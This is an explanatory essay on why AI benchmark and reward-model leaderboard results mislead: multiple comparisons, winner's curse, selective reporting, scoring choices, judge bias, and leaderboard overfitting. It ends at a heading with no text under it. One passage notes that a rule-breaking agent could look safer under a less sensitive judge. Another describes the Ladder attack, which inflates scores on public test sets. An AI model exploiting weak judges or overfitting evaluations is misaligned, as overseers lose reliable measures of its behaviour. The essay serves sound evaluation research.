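Sture Holm published a standard correction for testing many comparisons in 1979. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal. With k comparisons, the researcher sorts the p-values and checks the smallest against 0.05/k, the next against 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Only the comparisons before that point count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5 percent or less.

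Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which results count as significant. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models to write code while deliberately corrupting some of the rewards, then compared the peak scores with those from clean training. The p-values were 0.309 with 15 percent corruption, 0.028 with 25 percent and 0.023 with 30 percent. The last two are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but neither is significant under Holm's correction for three comparisons, which requires the smallest to be below 0.0167. The paper labels the values as unadjusted, which at least lets readers apply the correction themselves. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, found three intervals that excluded zero in their audit of a coding benchmark. They similarly label these as nominal and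 make no claim that covers the whole set of comparisons.

Holm's correction for all 4,950 pairs requires the smallest p-value to be no more than about 0.00001. An unpaired gap on RewardBench 2 would have to be nearly 7 points to meet that threshold, instead of 3.1.

A claim to first place is less exposed to this problem, provided the runner-up's score is reported. The leader has to beat the runner-up by a detectable margin, and among 100 equally good models, luck raises the second-best score almost as high as the best. The uncorrected test would therefore wrongly declare a winner in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

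### Correcting the winner's score

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse from a table of every model's result on every task. The full benchmark of N tasks stands in for the truth, and random draws from it stand in for the benchmark. Each draw takes m tasks, and the same task can come up more than once. The computer ranks all the models on the drawn tasks and notes how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. The adjustment is

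b = √(m/N) × the average excess over 5,000 draws,

and they subtract it from the published top score. The square root is there because a smaller set of tasks is noisier. The same procedure gives an adjustment for second place, third place and so on. Because each draw takes a task together with all the models' results on it, the method allows for models that fail on the same tasks.

The usual version of this technique, the bootstrap, draws as many tasks as the benchmark has. It works poorly when candidates have similar scores, because it treats the observed gap between them as real when it may be noise. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer tasks, N^0.9 for a benchmark of N tasks, or 268 when N is 500. In simulations where the true scores were known, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The usual bootstrap reduced this error to 0.46 points, and their version reduced it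 to 0.21.

The draws also show how certain each model's rank is. A model's probability of holding a given rank is the share of draws in which it holds that rank. Its 80 percent rank interval leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of its ranks across the draws. Going down the leaderboard, each model joins the current tier if at least one rank falls within its interval and the intervals of all models already in that tier. Otherwise, it starts a new tier.

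They applied this to 14 benchmarks with 50 to 988 tasks and 7 to 208 models. SWE-bench, which accounts for five of them, tests whether a system can fix real software bugs. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service, LiveBench covers coding, language and instruction following, and WildBench uses requests from real users. A selection:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in top tier |
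|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (raw win rate) | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

Across all 14, the adjustment to the top score ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeds 1 point in seven. In 12, more than one model shares the top tier. On SWE-bench Verified, two systems tie for first place, with 30.5 and 29.0 percent probabilities of being first, and the third-placed system has a 26.4 percent probability.

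The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and Xu and colleagues note that seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.9 points of inflation. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the previous record was inflated too, so a lead contains less inflation than a score does. In their figures, adjusting for inflation shrinks the gap between first and fifth place only from 2.40 to 2.13 points. A paired test is still needed to tell whether one system really beats another.

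As a check on real data, the models were ranked on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored again on the other half, 200 times. The winners' scores fell by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73. The correction reduces the systematic part of the error much more than the random part. In the simulations, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

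Real benchmarks don't fully meet the method's assumptions. It treats tasks as independent draws from one large pool, but the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues let each project's tasks vary together, the inflation hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to four. On Tau2 Telecom, similar grouping raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Their proof also assumes groups of models with exactly equal ability and clear gaps between the groups, which they describe as an idealization. The method can correct too much if the leader is far ahead of the other models. The tiers also depend on the chosen interval, and using 95 percent instead of 80 expands the top tier on SWE-bench Verified to 24 systems. The number of tasks per draw is a judgment call too, but smaller draws would have given larger adjustments on all 14 benchmarks,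 so the published figures are on the cautious side.

None of the 14 benchmarks ranks reward models. Two of them, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, rely on AI judges, and the method treats those judges' verdicts as fixed. The half-point adjustment on AlpacaEval 2 therefore leaves out disagreement between judges, which was probably the largest source of noise in Anand's pairwise experiment. The item-level results that Stanford AIMS Lab offers for RewardBench 2 should be enough to run the same analysis, as long as the draws keep the six domains separate.

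### The file drawer

A correction like this can only account for selection among published scores. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the wider difficulty the file-drawer problem. In the worst case, he wrote, journals contain the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95 percent sit in file drawers. Researchers can measure the problem in medicine because drug companies must register trials with the US regulator. Erick Turner and colleagues reported in 2008 that the regulator had judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and that journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive result.

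Developers of reward models don't register their training runs, so nobody can make the same count for them, but the possible effect can be calculated. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good variants, tests them all on RewardBench 2 and publishes only the best score. A rival trains one model, which is just as good, and publishes its score. If the errors are independent, the first developer leads by 2.1 points on average, and the lead exceeds the 3.1-point threshold about 21 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent if both had tried once. The 19 scores the developer left out would show that the lead was luck.

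### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of votes. Some developers tested several unreleased versions at once, and the leaderboard showed a score only for the version they released. In a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate vision leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. They found none from academic labs.

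They also submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can benefit from this noise by publishing only the better of two scores. With margins of about 20 points, doing so adds about 6 points on average without any improvement to the model.

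How much a developer gains from testing many variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues report incompatible figures from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure is believable as an estimate of luck alone. The highest score among 50 equally good variants exceeds their true score by 2.25 standard errors on average, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is roughly what 3,000 votes should give. The simulation also includes real differences in strength between variants, and a developer who picks a stronger variant releases a better model, which Arena considers a good thing and which does benefit users.

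Comparisons between developers are less reliable, because a developer that could test 27 versions had more chances of a high score than one that tested a single version. Arena says that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. It also says that it helped Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, to test nine unreleased models in early 2025. In its first reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that the developer releases. This reply disappointed the programmer Simon Willison because it doesn't address developers choosing which of dozens of tested models to release. Selection can also extend beyond one leaderboard. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used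 different models for different benchmarks.

Arena's best defense against lucky scores is that it keeps collecting votes, which move a variant that won by luck back toward its true score. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. RewardBench 2 and similar tests use fixed questions, so lucky scores don't get corrected this way. Their questions are also public, so a developer can test any number of variants without the benchmark's makers knowing. Liu and colleagues, however, report results for all eight models in their main Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including a 0.6-billion-parameter model that scores below several older ones.

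### The best checkpoint

The same choice can arise within a single training run. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and can report either the last one or the one that scored best. Results from Plesner and colleagues show that this choice can reverse a comparison. The scores below are average rewards on 90 programming problems, mostly the share of unit tests passed. "Corrupted" means that Plesner and colleagues reversed the test results for a random 10 percent of the groups of answers used in training.

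| Model | Training rewards | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | clean | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| GLM4 9B | corrupted | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | clean | 0.658 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | corrupted | 0.651 | 0.542 |

For both models, clean rewards give the higher score at the best checkpoint, but corrupted rewards give the higher score at the final one. Neither ranking is reliable with only one to three runs per row, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim that corruption helps. They report both the best and final scores, and warn that some of the best scores come from runs of different lengths, so longer runs had more chances to reach a high score.

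A checkpoint's high score can reflect a real advantage. The Llama model lost 15 points between its best and final checkpoints, far more than noise would explain, so stopping early would have produced a better model. But the published score is less reliable when it comes from the same questions used to pick the checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates selection from scoring for language models trained on mathematics, and finds that reusing the selection questions can overstate the gain. It leaves unresolved whether picking a checkpoint beats keeping the last one. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports mixed results for models that read emotions from brain signals. In one design, having more checkpoints to choose from mainly raised the score on the trials used for choosing. In another, one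 type of network kept part of its gain on other trials from the same sessions, across three datasets.

Some researchers use the test itself to choose among versions of their system. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audited systems that detect computer intrusions and found that the code for four of them picks a version using the test labels. Several others used fixed rules or separate data. No comparable audit seems to exist for reward models. While curating the data for Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on pairs that their own annotators had verified, which avoids this particular problem.

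### Which benchmarks and which rivals

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that researchers typically choose which rival models to compare with their own, re-score those rivals themselves and choose which benchmarks to report. The rivals may be poorly tuned when they are re-scored, but the choice of benchmarks can mislead readers even if every score is accurate.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately useless method. The task is to classify time series, such as heartbeats, by comparing them with known examples. The method discards the first quarter of every series, then applies the standard distance measure. It clearly beats the standard measure on 20 datasets chosen for the purpose, but results on the full archive show that it is a bad idea. A reader who sees only the 20 can't tell whether the authors chose them before or after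 seeing the results. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) finds that picking datasets can also distort comparisons between serious forecasting methods, even as the number of datasets grows.

The main table in Liu and colleagues' second paper allows a similar check for reward models and judges. Ten earlier systems have scores on all seven benchmarks, and four of them come first on at least one. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B leads on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench; GPT-4o on RMB and the human half of PPE; Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the correctness half of PPE; and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B on RewardBench 2. A developer who reported the average of three benchmarks could choose among 35 combinations. INF-ORM would have the highest average in 30 of them, Claude in three and GPT-4o in two. So the choice of benchmarks can change which of the ten comes first here, but a system with a broad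 lead usually keeps it. Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model beats all ten on every benchmark, so it would come first with any selection from these seven.

The comparison with newer judges is less complete. Ten more rows in the table cover judges and reward models that write out their reasoning, some of them the same model run in two ways. In these rows, 36 of the 70 benchmark cells contain only a dash, which according to the caption means that the model is unreleased. Skywork's model scores at least 2.5 points higher in each of the 34 filled cells, but none of the ten rows has a RewardBench 2 score or an average. Liu and colleagues had no way to obtain the missing scores, so the rivals' developers largely determined which benchmarks could be compared by choosing which ones to report.

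Some evidence suggests that selective reporting doesn't distort the overall picture of AI progress much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the general capability of language models twice, once from benchmarks that major developers report and once from benchmarks that they don't. If developers tuned their models for the reported benchmarks or published only flattering scores, the first estimate should be higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. But a benchmark counts as reported if any of eight companies has ever published a score on it, so the analysis would largely miss a company that leaves out only its own bad results. The analysis also covers general language models, whose scores outsiders often measure independently, which is less common for newly announced reward models.

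## Scoring choices that change which model wins

Even if developers published every run on every benchmark, they would still have to turn the models' raw answers into scores, and there is usually more than one sensible way to do that. Psychologists call this kind of freedom "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the defensible choices in collecting and analysing data that can each change the result.

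*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) measured how much researchers' choices in collecting and analyzing data can raise the false-positive rate. It simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment did nothing, so the usual test should have found an effect 5 percent of the time. Reporting whichever of two related outcomes worked better, or their average, raised that rate to 9.5 percent. Adding ten people per group when the first result fell short raised it to 7.7 percent, choosing whether to adjust for gender to 11.7 percent, and choosing whether to drop one of three experimental conditions to 12.6 percent. A researcher with all four freedoms found an effect 60.7 percent of the time. The paper also reports a real experiment that used such choices to "show" that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger.

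The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that none of this requires an intent to deceive. A researcher may look at the data, pick the analysis that seems most sensible and run only that one. But if the data had come out differently, another analysis would have seemed just as sensible. The 5 percent error rate holds only if the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data showed.

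Small scoring choices can add up on a leaderboard. If three choices each move the gap between two models by one point, there are eight ways to score the comparison. Taking the option that favors the same model each time gives a gap 1.5 points above the average of the eight, which is about half the minimum detectable difference on RewardBench 2. Error bars calculated from the number of questions don't account for this.

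### Averaging the same answers in two ways

JudgeBench's 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers fall into four categories of very different sizes. Liu and colleagues averaged the accuracies from the four categories. By that method, o3-mini at its highest effort setting beats their experimental 8-billion-parameter model by 86.2% to 83.4%. The experimental model is a variant of their main 8B model, also trained on pairs they had first discarded and then reused with the labels swapped. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, pointed out that JudgeBench's official method counts every pair equally. The table shows how many pairs each model judged correctly in each category, calculated from the published percentages.

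| System | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Math (56) | Coding (42) | Mean of four categories | Share of all 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, experimental | 123 | 77 | 50 | 36 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| o3-mini (high) | 104 | 88 | 49 | 42 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| Skywork 8B, main | 118 | 74 | 50 | 33 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 96 | 85 | 48 | 39 | 81.9 | 76.6 |

The category sizes are consistent with the published scores. Every percentage in these four rows corresponds to a whole number of pairs, and the overall score for o3-mini (high) matches the 80.9 on JudgeBench's leaderboard.

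Compared with o3-mini (high), the experimental Skywork model gets 19 more Knowledge pairs and one more Math pair right, but 11 fewer Reasoning pairs and six fewer Coding pairs. If all pairs count equally, Skywork wins by three. If the categories count equally, each contributes 25 points, so one of the 42 Coding pairs is worth 0.60 points and one of the 154 Knowledge pairs is worth 0.16. The six Coding pairs are then worth 3.6 points, more than the 3.1 for the 19 Knowledge pairs, and o3-mini wins. Likewise, the main Skywork model beats o3-mini (medium) when pairs count equally and loses to it when categories do.

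Neither average shows that one of the top two systems is better. A lead of three pairs out of 350 is too small for McNemar's test to detect, however much the two systems' errors overlap. The 2.8-point lead in the other direction is also too small. It would have to be at least 3.4 points to be detectable, even if the errors overlapped as much as these counts allow.

Liu and colleagues' choice also does not seem self-serving, because it made their own models look worse. They wrote that their models trail the best reasoning models on average, but the official method would have put one of them narrowly ahead. Averaging four category scores is natural, and RewardBench does it officially.

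The official RewardBench 2 score is also an average over categories, and weighting prompts equally would change the ranking much more here. In Malik and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Skywork's Qwen3-8B reward model by 79.5 to 78.4. If every prompt counted equally and the Ties score were an ordinary accuracy, Gemini would trail by 80.4 to 84.4 and fall from fifth place to about fourteenth among the 21 models listed. It does very well in Math, a small category, and comparatively badly in Focus, the largest. Gemini's rank therefore depends on the scoring rule, although developers can't pick the more flattering average because Malik and colleagues score every model the same way.

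### Batch size and other software settings

Two people can run the same reward model on the same pairs and get different accuracies. A user of RewardBench's software found that one model's accuracy on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset, rose from 42.9 to 48.0 percent when the user changed the batch size from 1 to 3. Batch size is the number of texts the computer processes at once, and it is supposed to affect only speed and memory use. The maintainers investigated immediately and described the results in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*.

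Bugs caused part of the problem. A DeBERTa model gave five identical copies of a text in one batch scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. For another model, the software cut off the ends of long texts, including the end marker, where a reward model's score is computed.

After the maintainers changed how the software cuts and pads texts, batch size still affected scores, but less than before. On 985 UltraFeedback prompts, a strong, correctly built reward model scored 76.4 percent at batch size 1, 77.1 at 5 and 77.6 at 20. The remaining differences come from rounding errors, which vary slightly with batch size. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers barely changed, from 2.64 to 2.63, but a tiny change in score can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied answers. The maintainers estimate the unavoidable error at 1 to 3 percent for most results.

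Using the wrong chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the answer, can also change the score. The model from the original complaint scored between 45.2 and 46.1 percent with the correct template, depending on batch size, and between 46.5 and 47.9 percent with a wrong one. The wrong template seems to have raised the score, although the two sets of runs may also have differed in how the software cut and padded the texts.

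The leaderboard is probably less unreliable than the move from 76.4 to 77.6 suggests, though that move is as large as the lead that put Skywork's model first on RewardBench in October 2024. When the maintainers ran an older, weaker model at the same batch sizes, it also gained about a point, so the gap between the two models changed by only 0.1. They also suspect that better reward models, which tend to separate good and bad answers more widely, are less sensitive to this noise. The risk is greater when a developer compares its own run with a score that a rival produced on other hardware with other settings. Skywork's October 2024 lead was the riskier kind of comparison because the rival's score was unverified.

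### Instructions, scales and unreadable verdicts

Unlike a trained reward model, an AI judge needs instructions. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts with each judge on RewardBench 2. One shows the judge all four answers and asks it to pick the best. The other asks it to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the highest rating wins. The researchers report each judge's better result, on the grounds that nobody has settled how best to prompt a judge and each should get its best chance.

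Reporting each judge's higher score from two prompts is reasonable if users will also pick the better prompt, but it gives judges two attempts at the benchmark and trained reward models only one. If the two prompts were equally good, luck would add about half a point to a judge's score. A real difference between the prompts could add much more. Malik and colleagues don't report the lower scores, so readers can't tell how much the ranking depends on this policy.

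The rating prompt also requires a rule for ties, because judges often give several answers the same rating. Malik and colleagues give half credit when the correct answer ties with one other for the top rating, a third when it ties with two, and a quarter when all four tie. A judge that rated every answer 7 would score 25 percent under this rule, but zero if ties counted as errors.

For graded benchmarks, the grading instructions affect how well the scores separate chatbots. Anand found that real differences between chatbots accounted for 4.8 percent of the variation in grades under a generic rubric and 8.4 percent under MT-Bench's own instructions and scale.

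Researchers must also decide what to do when a judge returns nothing usable. With MT-Bench's longer prompts, one of Anand's judges gave so many empty replies that Anand dropped it, along with 12 of the 50 questions. Restricting the comparison of the two sets of instructions to the questions, systems and judges they shared lowered the single-judge reliability ceiling from 0.804 to 0.798. This raised the number of questions needed to reach the conventional 0.8 from 860 to infinity, and Anand warns against quoting such question counts near a ceiling.

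Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) faced a worse version of this problem in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their software recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from the small model's replies becoming readable. Yang, Hou and Yang acknowledge this and treat the result as only suggestive.

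### The order and look of the answers

Position bias is the effect of answer order on an AI judge's verdicts. In Anand's pairwise experiment, a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge read its answer first rather than second. A researcher who always puts the new chatbot first would therefore report a win rate about 4.3 points above the average of the two orders, which is more than half the median published gain of 7.0 points.

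Putting every chatbot first against the same baseline only partly corrects for the advantage of being shown first. The average advantage cancels out when chatbots are compared with each other, but the advantage varies between chatbots, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Given that standard deviation, using only one order would typically change the gap between two chatbots by about 5 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because with only 24 questions some of the variation is noise.

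Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results removes position bias but doubles the number of judge calls. In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with an AI judge, 15.9 percent reported controlling the order. Some of the others presumably graded answers one at a time, so there was no order to control.

Better judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers, but order still changes some of their verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky answer pairs. Swapping the answers changed 32.0 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7 and 14.7 percent of those from four releases of the MiniMax M2 model. The figure for the newest release was 14.7 percent.

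Formatting also affects verdicts, and on RM-Bench it can change which trained reward model ranks first. Liu and colleagues report scores by difficulty level for nine earlier reward models. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks first of the nine on Easy comparisons (92.4), where the better answer has the richer style, but eighth on Hard ones (45.5), where the worse answer does. InternLM2-20B-Reward ranks eighth on Easy (79.4) and first on Hard (62.8). RM-Bench averages the levels, which hides this reversal. Skywork's newer 8B model beats all nine at every level.

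The evidence on formatting is thinner for AI judges. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from the research organization RAND that rewrites answers in controlled ways and checks whether a judge's verdict still matches the expected one. Some rewrites change only blank lines, spacing or indentation, while others paraphrase, lengthen or shorten the answer. Another test repeats the original answer unchanged. They used the tool to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges.

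On HarmBench, where the judge decides whether an answer is harmful, the judges averaged 50 to 62 percent after layout changes, 72 percent after paraphrasing and 68 percent on unchanged answers. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disrupts judges more than wording does, but they used only about ten samples per test, and their other results don't clearly support this. On FORTRESS, a test of misuse risks, the judges did better after layout changes (73 to 83 percent) than after paraphrasing (58 percent). On Persuade, a set of student essays graded from 1 to 6, they averaged 35 to 53 percent after layout changes and 38 percent on unchanged essays, so the low scores probably reflect the difficulty of matching the exact grade. The experiments are a good reason to run such checks on more data, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the effect.

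### Replacing the judge

Judge models change often, because developers retire old versions and researchers want the newest one. Yang, Hou and Yang tested how upgrading a judge affects its verdicts. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, on four datasets with known labels. Some experiments also used GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro as reference judges.

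| Dataset | Examples | Most accurate judge | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | GLM-5.1, 90.0% | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | 894 | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 1,997 | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | GLM-5.1, 68.0% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

No judge is best on all four datasets, and on two of them a model with 19 times as many parameters as another has no clear advantage. Of 18 comparisons between consecutive models in a series, only two showed a significant difference after Holm's correction, both between models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the three datasets of paired answers.

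Judges with similar accuracy can still reach different verdicts. Two judges that are each right on 86 percent of pairs can disagree on as many as 28 percent of them if their mistakes fall on different pairs. Yang, Hou and Yang measured the judges against labels and didn't use them to rank chatbots, so their results show that judges are not interchangeable but don't show how often a new judge would put a different chatbot first.

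A small test by Dev and colleagues suggests how that could happen. They edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that each showed the agent breaking a rule, and corrected another 16. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11 violations, while the other three judges each caught 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed four of the corrected records, while the others each failed one. An agent that sometimes breaks the rules would probably look safer with Opus as the judge, and a well-behaved agent would probably look worse with Gemini.

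Asking the same judge several times is a poor substitute for a second judge. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with the majority vote of three and 48.2 percent with the majority vote of five. Its repeated votes tend to share errors, with a correlation of at least 0.94 in the Qwen3 juries.

### How often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion

The largest study of these choices comes from social science, where researchers increasingly have language models label texts that people used to label by hand. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in its title as reaching wrong conclusions because of the choice of model, prompt or settings. The term covers both honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation.

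The study ran each of 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 language models and five to seven prompts, or about 90 to 126 combinations per task, which produced 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a political scientist might pose, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, it ran the same regression with the human labels and with each set of model labels, and checked whether the two results led to the same conclusion at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

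Their overall risk figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect:

risk = ½ × (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects),

where each term is a rate. For GPT-4o, the best model they tested, the rates are 26.3, 31.7 and 4.3 percent, so the risk is about 31 percent. For the smallest models it is about 50 percent. These numbers need a baseline, because guessing isn't always wrong. Labels assigned at random give a risk of about 53 percent, so the smallest models did hardly better than no labelling at all, while GPT-4o removed some two-fifths of the risk. Newer models might do better still, but size alone helped less and less. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters within the Llama family reduced the risk by only five points.

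Someone could nearly always produce a false effect or hide a real one by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. For those with a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed it in 68.3 percent. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two figures to just under 70 percent.

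Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70 percent. High labelling accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion, because errors that fall more heavily on one group than the other create a false difference or hide a real one. Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt style accounts for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in errors. Prompts could matter more than this figure suggests, because their statistical model explains only 15 percent of the variation, and the figure covers broad features such as whether a prompt includes examples, not the effect of rewording one.

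They tested 21 remedies that use some human labels. Using only 100 human labels, and none from the model, cut false positives to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 38 percent for methods that used model labels without correction. Two statistical corrections also reduced false positives, one of them to the nominal 5 percent, but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20 percent, the best result on average. Using human labels to choose the best model for each hypothesis reduced the risk by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

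The comparison favors human labels because Baumann and colleagues treated them as correct and removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. The study therefore could not count any human label as wrong.

### From text annotation to leaderboards

Comparing two chatbots with an AI judge has the same structure as testing one of these hypotheses. A language model labels each text in two groups as good or bad, and the researcher checks whether the share labeled good differs between the groups. Mistakes that favor one chatbot's style bias this gap. The warning about borderline results also applies, since many published gains are borderline.

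The 31 percent figure describes disagreement about statistical significance in tasks such as identifying ideology or the framing of a news story, with models up to GPT-4o. It doesn't apply to leaderboards, which rarely test for significance. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment using dozens of judges and prompts to rank the same chatbots.

Leaderboards also leave developers less freedom. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard come with fixed questions and a fixed baseline, so a developer who follows their published method has few choices left. Developers testing trained reward models have even fewer, since these models need no prompt and the right answers are already known. The remaining choices mostly involve averaging and software, and they usually change the result by a few points. Researchers who introduce their own questions, judge and grading instructions have almost as much freedom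 as the social scientists Baumann and colleagues describe. Most of the grade-based gains that Anand collected came from such one-off tests.

Using a small human sample is less promising here. People often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, and researchers can't discard every such pair without changing what they measure. Small samples also can't reliably detect small gains. With 100 votes, the margin of error on a win rate near 50 percent is about 10 points either way. If people prefer a new chatbot 57 percent of the time, researchers need about 400 votes for an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference.

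## Public test sets that are reused or leak into training

RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench keep the same questions for years, and anyone can download the questions and labels. A reward model can therefore gain points on these tests without getting better at judging new answers. This can happen through adaptive overfitting, in which a developer repeatedly uses a test's scores to decide what to try next and gradually fits the model to that test, without necessarily training on its questions. It can also happen through contamination, in which test material or a close copy of it ends up in the training data, even if the developer never looks at the scores.

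### How scores leak the answers

Suppose a developer picks k models before seeing any results and scores them all on n pairs. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every score lies within

√( ln(40k) / (2n) )

of that model's true accuracy. For RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, counted equally, this is 3.7 points for 100 models and 4.2 points for 1,000. Trying ten times as many models costs only half a point of precision.

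The bound no longer holds if the developer uses earlier scores to build later models. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt demonstrated this in *The Ladder* (2015) with an attack that works even with coin flips. The attacker creates 100 judges that guess at random and scores each one. A judge that gets 51 percent happens to be right slightly more often than wrong on these particular pairs, and a judge that gets 49 percent can be turned into one that gets 51 by reversing all its verdicts. The attacker then combines the 100 judges by majority vote. The expected score of the combined judge is about

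Φ( √( 2k / (πn) ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers, that is 67 percent. GPT-4o itself gets 57 percent of those pairs right, going by the category scores that Liu and colleagues report. On any new pair, the combined judge would still be right only half the time. RewardBench is larger and holds out longer, but 1,000 random judges would reach 68 percent there.

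Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that reveals less. It stores the best score so far, B, and a step size, η. If a new submission scores more than B + η on the hidden test, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η, and stores it as B. Otherwise it shows B again. Most coin-flipping judges would get the same number back, so the attacker would learn almost nothing from them. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable η, the published best score stays within about

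( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3)

of the best true accuracy among the k submissions, up to a constant factor, however cleverly contestants use the feedback. For 1,000 submissions to a test of RewardBench's size, the expression comes to 17 points. The proof therefore shows that the error grows slowly, but it doesn't provide a useful error bar.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a related method, the reusable holdout, in the same year. It answers each query about a model with the result from the training data unless the result on the hidden data differs by more than a threshold, and it adds random noise so that the answers reveal little about individual test items. Both methods need someone to control developers' access to the labels, and no one does this for public preference benchmarks.

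### Why the damage was small elsewhere

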